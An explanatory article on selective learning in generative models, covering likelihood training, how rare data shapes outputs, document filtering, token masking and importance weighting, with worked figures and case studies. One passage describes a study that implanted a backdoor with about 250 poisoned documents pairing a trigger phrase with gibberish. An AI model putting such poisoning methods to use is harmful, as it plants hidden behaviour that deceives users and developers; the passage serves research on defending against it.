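# Selective learning in generative models: choosing documents, weighting examples and weighting tokens

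## Why likelihood training learns every pattern in its data

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples and then produces new ones of the same kind. The language models behind chatbots generate text; other models generate images, sound or video. Developers of language models gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and adjust the model to give that text the highest probability it can. This method, called maximum-likelihood training, does not distinguish between the text developers wanted and the text they failed to keep out. Selective learning means making that distinction at some point in training. Developers can leave documents out, count some examples more heavily than others, or switch off learning on individual words. Some researchers would instead train on everything and shape the model by other means.

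### Predicting the next token

A language model represents text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The book *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this as by far the most popular way to build a model of human text. It traces the idea to Markov and to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 proposed the same set-up with single characters as tokens and a look-up table in place of the model.

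The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, based on the tokens before it. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and 13.8 if it was one in a million. The probability of a whole document is the product of these token probabilities, so the document's negative log-probability is the sum of its token losses. Lowering the total loss is therefore the same as raising the likelihood of the data. Training computes the loss on a small random batch of text, changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the rest of the corpus.

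### Why the model has to cover everything

What this procedure aims at has an exact description, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out. Write data(x) for the share of the corpus that consists of the text x, and model(x) for the probability that the model gives to x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between the two is

KL(data ‖ model) = Σₓ data(x) × log [ data(x) / model(x) ]

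The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Splitting the logarithm in its formula gives one term that depends only on the data and another that equals the average loss per document. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the divergence.

The order of the two arguments in the KL divergence matters a great deal. For a corpus that is 99% ordinary text and 1% unwanted text, KL(data ‖ model) is zero if the model produces unwanted text 1% of the time, 0.082 if it does so once in a million times, and infinite if it never does. KL(model ‖ data), which sums over what the model produces instead of what the data contain, is only 0.01 for a model that never produces the unwanted text.

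Statisticians call the first direction mode-covering. A mode is a region where probability is concentrated, such as a genre or the tone of a particular forum. The model is penalized only modestly for putting probability where the data have none, but it must give some probability to all of the data. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) adds that language models often see each text only once in training, so they have to spread a little probability everywhere to allow for tokens they have not yet seen. The results are worse when a model is too small to represent its data. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes how maximum likelihood spreads such a model across all the modes and puts most of its probability in the gaps between them, where it produces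 nonsensical sentences or images unlike anything in the data.

*Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Li and Malik, 2018) gives two reasons not to reverse the divergence, which would let the model drop modes. First, the developer can't control which modes the model drops, so the 1% that disappears might as easily be poetry as abuse. Second, when the set of training examples is finite, the reversed divergence rules out any output outside that set, which defeats the purpose of having a model.

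Developers also want the coverage for later training. After this first stage, pretraining, they usually train the model further by picking out good answers and reinforcing them, which works only if the model already produces such answers occasionally. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure the fraction of responses in the data to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability they have in the data. They prove that next-token prediction reduces this fraction, and can do so faster than it reduces the divergence itself. The proof applies whether or not a rare response is a good one.

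Likelihood training covers only the patterns in the collected data, which can lack rare patterns that exist in the world. If a pattern appears in one in a thousand texts on average and the developers collect a thousand texts, there is about a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A model that only matches the frequencies in its data will then give the pattern a probability of zero.

### From 1% of the data to 91% of the answers

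Covering an unwanted 1% would be a small matter if the model produced it one time in a hundred, whatever the occasion. But people give a model a prompt, and the prompt changes the odds. Suppose that 1% of a corpus is unwanted, and that a certain prompt is 1,000 times likelier to occur in that part than in the rest. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the prompt by this ratio:

(0.01 / 0.99) × 1,000 ≈ 10.1

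Odds of 10.1 to 1 are a probability of 10.1/11.1, or 91%. The ideal model, meaning the one with the lowest possible loss, therefore continues this prompt in the unwanted way about nine times in ten, and any other rate would make it a worse predictor of its corpus. With an unwanted share of 0.1% the probability is still 50%, and with 0.01% it is 9%. An ordinary prompt can reach a ratio of 1,000, since ten tokens in a row, each twice as likely in the unwanted part as elsewhere, give a ratio of 1,024.

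*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the lowest-loss predictor for an artificial corpus in which every document has one of a fixed number of topics, and each topic is a set of token probabilities. This predictor is a mixture of the topics, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) derives the same rule for a model that has to infer which synthetic language it is reading. Cagnetta and Christensen also trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all language models, and these converged on the ideal mixture once the training tokens well outnumbered the parameters of the process that had generated the data. With many topics and less data, they settled on a simpler rule that predicts from the token counts in the prompt. A model following this simpler rule still continues in whatever manner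 the prompt began.

Conversely, if a prompt is 1,000 times more likely in the *wanted* part of the corpus, the probability of an unwanted continuation drops to 0.001%. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate the many characters in its data, real and fictional. On this account, a prompt that looks like a conversation with a helpful assistant makes helpful continuations the most probable. One could therefore argue for training on everything, on the grounds that what matters is which part of the corpus the model draws on and that developers can influence this.

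A model can learn a pattern that appears in only a tiny share of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text to which they had deliberately added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Bayes' rule helps explain this result. The trigger presumably occurs almost nowhere else in the corpus, so its presence favours the poisoned documents by a likelihood ratio large enough to outweigh their tiny share. Unwanted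 material that gets in by accident seldom has such a distinctive marker, so the model would probably need more than 250 documents to learn it.

### What the unwanted part contains

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, list falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code as things that web text teaches a model to imitate. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had a language model label three million pages from three web corpora. They counted text as toxic if it promoted such things as hatred, fraud or self-harm, and 2.1–4.1% of the text was toxic, depending on the corpus. Another 3.4–10.6% dealt with the same subjects without promoting them, as news reports and health pages do. They also gave leading models of the time seemingly harmless openings that touched on these subjects, and 26.7%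 of the 10,376 continuations contained harmful text. If 3% of the training text is toxic, a prompt need only be twelve times likelier in toxic text than in other text to produce a rate of about 27%, though other causes may well have contributed. An older comparison, cited in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), also points to the data as the origin, because the worst outputs of models trained only on Wikipedia were less toxic than those of models trained on other internet text.

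Models trained on likelihood produce falsehoods for two reasons. The first is that they imitate their data. Aboulalaâ observes that no term in the training objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a statement is typical of the corpus, whether or not it is true. The second is the hedging described above, which selection does little to reduce. Aboulalaâ cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, must invent facts at a rate of roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training text, however good that text is.

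Models can also reproduce some passages word for word, which matters for copyright and, where the passage is someone's address, for privacy. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They fed in 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so completely that it generated nearly the whole book when given the first few words of the opening chapter. Researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

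Dangerous knowledge is the hardest kind to separate out, because a page that contains it may be accurate, polite and useful to most readers. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, want models that can help with biology research but not with making biological weapons. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They wanted the model not to learn medicine (the forget domain) but still to learn biology and other related subjects (the retain domain).

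### One objective for all the methods

All the selective methods fit into one formula. In place of the plain sum of losses, the developer minimises

Σᵢ Σₜ w(i,t) × loss(i,t)

where i runs over the examples (usually documents), t runs over the tokens in each, and w(i,t) is the training weight, the number that multiplies the loss on that token. A weight of zero means that the model does not learn from that prediction at all. The methods differ in which weights they allow.

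| Method | Training weight w(i,t) |
|---|---|
| Plain maximum likelihood | 1 for every token |
| Document filtering | 0 or 1, the same for all tokens of a document |
| Example weighting | any positive number, the same for all tokens of an example |
| Token weighting and masking | any number, chosen token by token |

In example weighting, the number is usually an importance weight, which is the example's probability in the desired data divided by its probability in the available data. Working token by token makes sense when the unwanted part is smaller than a document. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model that was trained on English documents but learned some basic French, apparently from French phrases in those documents. A document filter would have had to discard a great deal of English to remove those phrases.

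The model still uses a token with zero weight as context for predicting later tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore distinguish loss masking from removal, which also replaces the token with a placeholder. This replacement is outside the formula because it changes the model's input, not just what the model learns to predict.

A person or, more often, a classifier has to decide which material is unwanted, and recall and precision measure how well it does so. Recall is the share of the unwanted material that the filter catches, and precision is the share of what it catches that is unwanted. Lowering the score at which a classifier flags a page raises recall but usually lowers precision. The best labelling prompt of Mendu and colleagues reached a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.87 on toxic pages. Suppose it did as well on a million documents of which 10,000 were unwanted. It would remove about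 9,080 documents, 1,180 of them harmless, and leave 2,100 unwanted ones behind. For the prompt in the worked example, the ideal model's probability of an unwanted continuation would then fall from 91% to 68%, and getting it below 10% would require a recall of about 99%. The filter's precision would be lower on the web, because Mendu and colleagues tested it on 491 chosen pages with a far higher share of toxic material. When the target is rarer, false alarms make up more of what a filter catches.

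Supporters of document filtering accept losing some useful text so that the model never trains on the unwanted material. Example weighting keeps nearly all the data and changes how much each example counts, while token masking is meant to select more finely than either. Others disagree with all three approaches and think the unwanted content belongs in the training data. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) argues for a version of this view, in which the model learns from undesirable text but is trained not to imitate it.

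These camps disagree on four questions, all of which experiments can help answer. Does weighting still make any difference to a model large enough to fit all of its data, both wanted and unwanted? Must a model have seen abuse or instructions for a weapon to recognise and refuse them? How accurate do the labels have to be, if a few hundred missed documents can be enough to teach a model a pattern? And how much further training does somebody else need to restore what developers left out?

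## Choosing which documents to train on

A developer who does not want a model to learn something can remove the documents that teach it from the training data. Advocates of document filtering argue that this is safer than correcting the model afterwards, because there is no need to suppress what the model never saw. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out that methods for making a trained model forget often leave the knowledge recoverable or damage other abilities. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions does not remove the answers, so a cleverly written prompt may still draw them out. Rathi and Radford describe a perpetual cat-and-mouse game in which developers block one prompt and attackers find another. The argument for filtering is strongest for models that anyone can download, because whoever runs such a model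 can train away its refusals.

### From a definition to a smaller corpus

Developers first define what they want to exclude or keep, and people or a strong language model label a sample of pages accordingly. Labelling the whole corpus this way would cost too much, so the developers train a small classifier on the sample and use it to score every document. They choose a threshold, drop the documents on the wrong side of it, and train the model on the rest. Some first narrow the documents with a check that takes less computation than the classifier. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project searched 400 million documents for about 6,000 suspicious terms and sent only documents containing at least two of them to a classifier, which kept the added computation below 1%.

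### Filters for quality

Developers use the same steps to pick out well-written or informative text, and these quality filters have had far more testing than filters for dangerous content. Developers usually apply them after a round of simple rules. For the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), such rules removed 76% of 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, by screening for banned words in web addresses, boilerplate phrases and very short pages.

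Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe the filter for GPT-3. They trained a classifier to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia and books, from raw Common Crawl, and gave each web page a score between 0 and 1. A fixed threshold would have kept only pages that resembled the curated text. They instead drew a new random threshold for every document and kept it if

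draw from Pareto(9) > 1 − score

The Pareto distribution produces mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one. In the software they used, a draw exceeds x with probability (1 + x)⁻⁹, so a document with score s is kept with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹. That is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. A few pages unlike anything in the curated set therefore get through, which preserves some variety. A higher exponent makes the filter stricter. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open training corpus, reports that with a similar classifier an exponent of 9 kept 6% of documents and an exponent of 3 kept 24%.

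*DataComp-LM* (2024) compared filters by fixing the model and the training recipe and varying only the data. The best filter was one of the simplest, a fastText classifier, which uses only the words and short word sequences on a page. One-billion-parameter models trained on its selection scored 30.2 on a combined scale of 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They scored 28.6 when a language model instead judged whether each page was helpful, and 27.5 without a classifier.

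The examples of good text mattered more than the strictness of the filter. *DataComp-LM* used synthetic answers to instructions and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five as examples. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with these examples, 37.5 with a mixture like GPT-3's, and 35.7 with Wikipedia. Keeping the top 10% of documents instead of the top 20% added 2.3 points. The resulting dataset is DCLM-Baseline.

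FineWeb-Edu came out in the same month and consists of web pages chosen for their educational value. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the language model Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. The researchers focused the prompt on school-level knowledge so that the model would not simply reward technical papers. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades and kept pages with a grade of at least 3. This cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion and took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Developers still use the dataset, for example in *EngGPT2* (2026).

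The filtering also narrowed what the model covered. Models trained on the unfiltered text were better at predicting Reddit, 4chan and the broad web, while those trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code. As a side effect, the classifier also reduced the share of pages about business, entertainment and travel.

Such a classifier's scores can differ from people's judgements of quality. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, rebuilt the DCLM classifier and found odd documents among those it rated as certain to be good. Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights, tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small set of pages that its staff had chosen to be tricky, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the DCLM classifier ranked a good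 page above a bad one 65% of the time, FineWeb-Edu's 52% and Reflection's own 91% (chance is 50%). Models trained on DCLM's ranking also needed about 1.35 times as much computation as those trained on Reflection's to reach the same loss on web text. Reflection used its own labels and validation text, and did not compare exam scores, on which FineWeb-Edu does best.

The Beam report also gives reasons to be wary of standard filter settings. Its developers sorted pages by subject before filtering, because the usual rules would have removed 80–88% of the mathematical, scientific and programming text they eventually kept. They then split the English web text into twenty quality tiers. With a fixed training budget, a stricter filter means repeating the remaining text more often. The smallest models did best on the top three tiers and the largest ones tested did best on the top six, so the developers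 kept nine for the full model. *DataComp-LM* had found that the ranking of datasets at small scale predicts the ranking at 7 billion parameters quite well. The two findings are compatible, because the better of two filters can stay the same while the best threshold changes. If the trend in Beam's data continues, a filter tuned on small models will be too strict for large ones, and with enough computation it may be best to filter very little.

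Seo and colleagues propose a filter that uses much less compute and needs no examples of good text. It computes the average and spread of the word frequencies on each page and drops the pages furthest from the median. Ordinary prose mixes common words like "the" with rarer ones in fairly stable proportions, but keyword lists and garbled text do not. On a corpus of 6 billion tokens, filtering took 15 minutes, against 216 GPU-hours for scoring pages with a small language model, and the filter gave the best average score on 20 tests. However, it doesn't distinguish rare text from bad text. When they added Chinese pages amounting to 1% of an English corpus, the filter treated nearly all of them as noise. Once the Chinese pages reached 20%, it dropped them no more often than random selection would. Seo and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a model can't learn a language from a handful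 of pages.

### Choosing documents by their measured effect

All these filters rest on a guess about which documents will help. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, measure the help directly. They define a document's influence as

influence(x) = reference loss before training on x − reference loss after one training step on x

where the reference loss is the model's loss on a separate task, in their case predicting the last word of a passage. The model first trains on random documents for 10,000 steps. A copy of it then takes a single step on each of a sample of held-out documents, and the change in reference loss gives each one's influence. A small language model learns to predict these values from the text and scores the whole corpus. The main model trains on a fifth of the documents, drawn at random with a preference for high scores, and the cycle starts again.

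The repetition is necessary because which documents help most changes as the model learns. In a 1-billion-parameter model, documents' influence at step 10,000 had a correlation of only 0.32 with their influence at step 40,000. Across nine tests, MATES raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 45.8% for a 410-million-parameter model and from 46.4% to 47.5% for the 1-billion-parameter model. These gains are about twice the error expected from the number of test questions. *BLISS* (2025), which presents a lighter method of the same family, reports 45.7% from its own test of the published 410-million-parameter MATES model. DSIR, which selects pages that resemble Wikipedia, did no better than random choice.

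One weakness is the assumption that documents act independently, so that the influence of a batch is the sum of its parts. Two copies of a useful page each receive a high score, although the second adds little. Selection also takes considerable computation. *DAiSy* (2026), a successor that selects continuously, reports that selection took 43 of the 77 GPU-hours for a version of MATES on a 124-million-parameter model. The share shrinks as the model grows, and Yu and colleagues put it at 11.5% of the computation for their largest model. It remains doubtful whether the extra computation is worthwhile. In the benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025), a classifier for educational value beat every influence-based method, including one that used measured influences instead of predicted ones.

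### Filtering out knowledge of weapons

Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied filtering to text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several classifiers:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples;
- the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content;
- a comparison of two models' losses, which flags a document if a model specialised in weapons text predicts it much better than an ordinary one;
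- fastText;
- a search for the names of dangerous items.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had Claude write some. The harmful documents answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, and the harmless ones answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96 (F1 combines recall and precision, and 1 is perfect), and the small model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model, either alone or with a second check by Sonnet or the list of names.

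They then trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. To keep the number of examples equal, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. Filtering with the small model alone reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Accuracy on MMLU, including its chemistry and biology questions, did not drop significantly, and neither did the ability to predict code and prose. Results in mathematics were noisier, with losses at some filtering thresholds and gains at others.

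The second check by Sonnet backfired. Models trained on data filtered that way scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones Sonnet had classified well. A classifier's score on convenient test documents is therefore a poor guide to how well it filters, and the only sure test is to train a model on the documents it keeps.

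This is encouraging evidence that a filter can reduce dangerous knowledge without reducing related knowledge, but the effect was small, with two thirds of the margin remaining. The unfiltered model also knew little, so the experiment can't show how much knowledge a filter would remove from a far more capable model. The researchers chose this threshold from several after seeing the results, so the filter may look slightly more effective than it is.

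Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering to stop models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It had found that removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects, and it expected that a filter broad enough to work would also remove much ordinary science. It also expected models to depend less on what they had memorised as they got better at looking things up.

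### What developers say they filter

Public statements in 2026 are brief. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI says it filters training data for quality, reduces personal information, and uses classifiers to prevent or reduce harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only personal information by name, but it also attributes part of the model's better alignment to the composition of the pretraining data. Reflection says it removed harmful content and personal information before training Beam.

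OpenAI was more specific about the open-weight model it released in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had filtered that model's pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI didn't give a threshold or an error rate in any of these statements, so outsiders can't tell how much unwanted text remains. In the Fortune article, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about their data, which she attributed to competition and fear of copyright claims.

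### What a threshold costs

Suppose 1% of a million documents are unwanted, and a filter catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It removes 9,500 bad documents and 19,800 good ones, and leaves 500 bad ones behind. About two thirds of the documents it removes are good, because good documents outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1.

Suppose a stricter threshold raised recall to 99% but wrongly flagged 10% of the good documents. The last row of the table is for the earlier example prompt, which had a 91% chance of an unwanted continuation before filtering.

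| | 95% recall, 2% false alarms | 99% recall, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad documents dropped | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Good documents dropped | 19,800 | 99,000 |
| Bad documents left | 500 | 100 |
| Probability of an unwanted continuation | 34% | 10% |

The first filter removes about two good documents for each bad one. The second removes 400 more bad documents than the first, but also 79,200 more good ones, or 198 for each extra bad one.

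False alarms cluster around the forbidden subject, so they can do more damage than an evenly spread loss of 2% of the corpus, which a developer with more web text than it can use might accept. If the corpus contains 50,000 harmless pages on biology and chemistry, and all 19,800 false alarms fall among them, the filter removes about 40% of those pages. An average over many subjects would barely show the effect, so Chen and colleagues tested chemistry and biology separately.

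### When a document is too coarse a unit

Filters that keep or delete whole documents can remove too many long texts. When Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, they first deleted any document that shared a 13-word sequence with a test, which "overly penalized long documents such as books". If each page independently had a 1% chance of a false match, a 300-page book would be deleted about 95% of the time. They switched to cutting out the matching words and the text around them, and deleted the whole document only if this left it in more than ten pieces.

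According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the filter for C4, a web corpus from 2019, removed every page that contained any word from a list of obscenities. It removed abusive pages, but also long news reports that quoted one such word. A classifier that scores whole documents can make the opposite mistake and keep a long textbook that contains one dangerous paragraph, because the paragraph hardly changes the score. A developer who selects whole documents must either discard the textbook or train on the paragraph.

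This choice is easier when the units being filtered are smaller than a document. For scanned documents, Beam's developers removed individual bad pages and joined the rest, discarding the whole document only if more than a tenth of its pages contained runaway repetition. In *SELECting over Tokens*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filtered single tokens, using a classifier that marks each one as informative or noise. Models trained on the cleaned text did over 1% better on average than those trained with the best document-level rules, and the method kept 17% more tokens.

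Dangerous knowledge also seems to be concentrated in a small part of the text. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing what a model has learned back to its training data, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model mostly on text related to biosecurity and estimated how much each token had helped it on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

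## Weighting examples by importance

Example weighting can make scarce material count for more and plentiful material count for less, whereas a filter can only keep or drop a document. The weights are hard to choose, and importance weighting sets them by comparing the available data with the data the developer wanted.

### The identity behind the weights

Let q(x) be the probability of an example x in the collected data, and p(x) its probability in the target distribution, the data the model should learn. The developer wants a low average loss over the target but has only examples drawn from q. In *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, Kimura and Hino (2024) set out the standard solution, which is to multiply and divide by q(x):

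Σₓ p(x) × loss(x) = Σₓ q(x) × [ p(x) / q(x) ] × loss(x)

The left side is the average loss over the target. The right side is an average over the collected data, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Suppose that 90% of the collected texts are informal, with an average loss of 3, and 10% are formal, with an average loss of 2. If the target is half informal and half formal, its average loss is 2.5. Dividing each group's share of the target by its share of the collected texts gives weights of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for informal texts and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for formal ones. The weighted average loss over the collected texts is then 0.9 × 0.556 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 2.5, the same as for the target. Minimising the weighted loss therefore gives the same model as minimising the loss on target data. However, Byrd and Lipton found that weights can lose their effect on networks able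 to fit every example.

The identity holds only if the collected data cover the target, meaning that q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is. No weight can make up for a kind of example that the collection lacks. Examples that are in the collection but not in the target do no harm, because their weight is zero and the method filters them out. *DataFlex* (2026), which presents software for choosing data during training, credits Zhao and colleagues with showing that mixing data sources is also a form of weighting, with one weight per source.

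Weights can also reduce the influence of unwanted material, but the effect is rather weak. In the earlier example of a prompt with a 91% chance of an unwanted continuation, giving the unwanted 1% of the corpus a weight of 0.1 would only lower that chance to about 50%. Weighting works better for correcting proportions, and developers mostly use it for that.

### Getting the ratio from a classifier

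Nobody can write down p(x) or q(x) for a photograph or a web page, but the weight needs only their ratio, and a classifier can supply it. The developer mixes equal numbers of target and collected examples and trains a classifier to output c(x), the probability that x came from the target. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier outputs

c(x) = p(x) / [ p(x) + q(x) ], and therefore c(x) / [ 1 − c(x) ] = p(x) / q(x)

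The importance weight is the classifier's odds that an example came from the target set rather than the collected set. An output of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and an output of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. If the two sets differ in size, the developer multiplies the odds by the number of collected examples divided by the number of target examples.

Filtering only requires a classifier to rank examples correctly, but weighting uses the scores themselves, so the classifier must be calibrated. Of the examples it scores at 0.8, for instance, 80% should come from the target. Errors near the top of the scale distort the weights most. If the true probability is 0.90 and the classifier outputs 0.99, the weight p/(1 − p) is 99 instead of 9.

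Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, recommend checking the classifier's calibration on held-out examples and correcting its scores if needed. They call this check necessary but insufficient. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly calibrated on two sets of equal size, but it gives every example a weight of 1.

Song, Miao and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Maximum Likelihood Training for Text Generation with Density Ratio Estimation*, added a text generator's own output to its training data. They weighted each text by the ratio of its probability in real text to its probability in the mixture. A classifier can be used to estimate this ratio, but they judged such classifiers to be typically poorly calibrated, and they would have had to recalibrate theirs repeatedly as the generator changed. They instead trained a network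 to estimate the ratio directly.

### Balancing a collection of faces

Choi and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. They built a large collection in which 90% of the faces were women's and a reference set in which half were. The reference set ranged from a tenth of the large collection's size to the same size. They used the gender labels only to build these sets and to judge the results, so the classifier had to learn what distinguished the two sets without gender labels.

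They then trained BigGAN, an image generator, on both sets together, weighting each image from the unbalanced collection by the classifier's odds and each reference image by 1. BigGAN trains against a second network instead of by maximum likelihood, but the identity also applies to its loss.

They measured bias as the gap between the share of women in the generated images and the share in the reference set. Weighting shrank this gap by 49.3% on average compared with training on the same images unweighted. The reduction was 23.9% with a collection that was 80% women, and 32.5% when the sets differed in both gender and hair colour. Weighting slightly lowered image quality. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable images, so the large, unbalanced collection was still useful.

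Choi and colleagues had first tried a simpler method, a small version of the train-on-everything approach. They trained a conditional model on all the images, each labeled with the set it came from, and then used it to generate images of the reference kind. In the test with 90% women, the weighted model's gap was 25% smaller than the conditional model's. The researchers suspect that the label was too weak a signal for the model to learn how the sets differed. But when the sets differed in two attributes, the weighted model's advantage was only 4.4%, so the experiment is not strong evidence against conditioning in general.

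Choi and colleagues also expected weighting to make other features of the generated images less varied, because the extra images of men all derived from the few in the data.

### What a weighted set is worth

Statisticians measure this cost with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the losses on single examples vary independently with variance σ², a plain average of n of them has variance σ²/n, and a weighted average has variance σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives n = (Σw)²/Σw², which is the actual number of examples when the weights are equal.

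If one kind of text makes up 10% of a collection and 91% of the target, then out of a thousand examples, 900 have a weight of 0.1 and 100 have a weight of 9.1. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 8,290, so the thousand examples carry as much information as 1,000²/8,290, or about 121, equally weighted ones. In a collection like Choi and colleagues', with nine women to every man and a balanced target, a thousand examples carry as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

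The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above a ceiling with the ceiling itself. The table shows its effect on the thousand examples, along with that of a gentler option described by Kimura and Hino, which raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1, in this case one half.

| Weights | Share of total weight on the rare kind | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (0.1 and 9.1) | 91% | 121 |
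| Clipped at 5 | 85% | 139 |
| Clipped at 3 | 77% | 167 |
| Clipped at 1 | 53% | 331 |
| Square roots | 51% | 344 |
| All equal | 10% | 1,000 |

Clipping the weights makes the average less noisy but biases it. With a ceiling of 3, the ideal model would produce the rare kind 77% of the time instead of 91%. More data would reduce the noise but not this bias, so a low ceiling makes most sense when there are few examples. Kimura and Hino also describe a relative weight, p/[(1 − λ)q + λp], which can never exceed 1/λ and likewise reduces noise but adds bias.

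Developers also clip weights that do not come from a target distribution. *AdNanny* (2026), which describes a language model for advertising, gives less weight to examples on which the model has already made good progress and keeps all weights between a floor and a ceiling for stability.

### How OpenAI repaired a filter's side effects

The best-known use of classifier odds corrected a problem that document-style filtering had caused. DALL·E 2, a 2022 image generator, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Before training, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all of them, despite many false alarms, because it expected that teaching a model more later would be easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

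To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the filtered images and one on the unfiltered ones. The filtered model produced less explicit material. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have had a bias of their own. Word counts in the captions supported this suspicion, as the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

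These averages are too small to explain the result for chief executives by themselves. They lower the ratio of "woman" to "man" by about 9%, so a model that drew a woman 25% of the time would now do so 23% of the time. Perhaps the filters affected some kinds of picture much more than the average, or the model amplified the shift.

OpenAI explained its correction with a hypothetical dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, the remaining data is two thirds cats and one third dogs, and a model trained on it will draw too many cats. Multiplying the loss on every dog picture by 2 restores the balance, as if each dog picture appeared twice. The identity gives weights of 1.5 for dogs and 0.75 for cats, which have the same ratio of two to one.

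For the real dataset, OpenAI trained a classifier on equal numbers of unfiltered and filtered images to predict which dataset an image came from, so nobody had to list the categories. Each image's loss weight was the classifier's odds that it came from the unfiltered dataset. An image with a probability of 0.8 of being from that dataset received a weight of 4 (0.8/0.2).

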